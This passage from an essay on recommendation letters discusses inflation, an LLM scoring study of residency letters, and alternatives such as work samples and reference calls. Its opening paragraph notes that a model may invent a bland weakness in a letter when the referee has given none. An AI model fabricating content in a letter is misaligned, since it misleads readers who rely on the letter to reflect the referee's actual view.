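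If every letter must include a weakness, a model that has been given none may invent one, or offer something harmless such as "could delegate more". Readers would then learn to ignore the weaknesses as well as the praise. It would be safer to ask the referee for a weakness and tell the model to include it in the referee's own words, which would protect the rare serious warning.

### Reading letters differently, or replacing them

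A committee could try to extract more from letters before giving up on them. In *Optimizing the Evaluation of Letters of Recommendation*, Morales-Ramirez, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT score 88 letters for 30 residents in obstetrics and gynaecology, half of whom later had persistent academic deficiencies. One part of the scoring scheme added two points for phrases such as "exceptional student" and subtracted two for words such as "struggled". Residents with deficiencies averaged 4.49 on this part, compared with 6.00 for the others. The four with several deficiencies averaged 2.15.

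With so few residents, the size of the difference is very uncertain, and the other two parts of the scheme showed no significant overall difference. Still, the result suggests that referees' choice of superlatives carried some information. A scoring system like this would be particularly vulnerable to AI drafting, because if a model described everyone as exceptional, everyone would get the points. A committee adopting it now would need to check that it still works on recent letters.

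Alternatively, institutions can rely less on what referees write. Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 review estimated the correlation with job performance at 0.26 for reference checks, 0.54 for work samples and 0.51 for structured interviews. In a work sample, candidates do a piece of the actual job. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions and interviewers score the answers against a guide. Later researchers have argued that such estimates were too high, particularly for work samples. Both methods still avoid the main problem with inflated letters, because the institution sees the candidate's performance for itself.

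Employers must supervise a work sample, or the candidate may have a model do it. Interviewers can be lenient too, and a one-hour exercise won't show whether somebody is reliable over a year. These methods are also expensive. An employer with six finalists can give each of them a realistic task, but a university with 20,000 applicants probably can't. The university might first use letters only to look for serious warnings, then use the more expensive methods on the candidates who are left.

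Calling the referee takes less time than setting a work sample. The caller can ask what the candidate found difficult, or which of two students the referee would choose, and follow up on a vague answer. A model can't easily polish a spontaneous reply. But the referee still wants the student to get the place. Referees may also be more candid with a friend than with a stranger, so calls could favour applicants whose referees the committee already knows. Asking every referee the same questions and writing down the answers would make calls fairer, although referees might be less frank if they knew the caller was taking notes.
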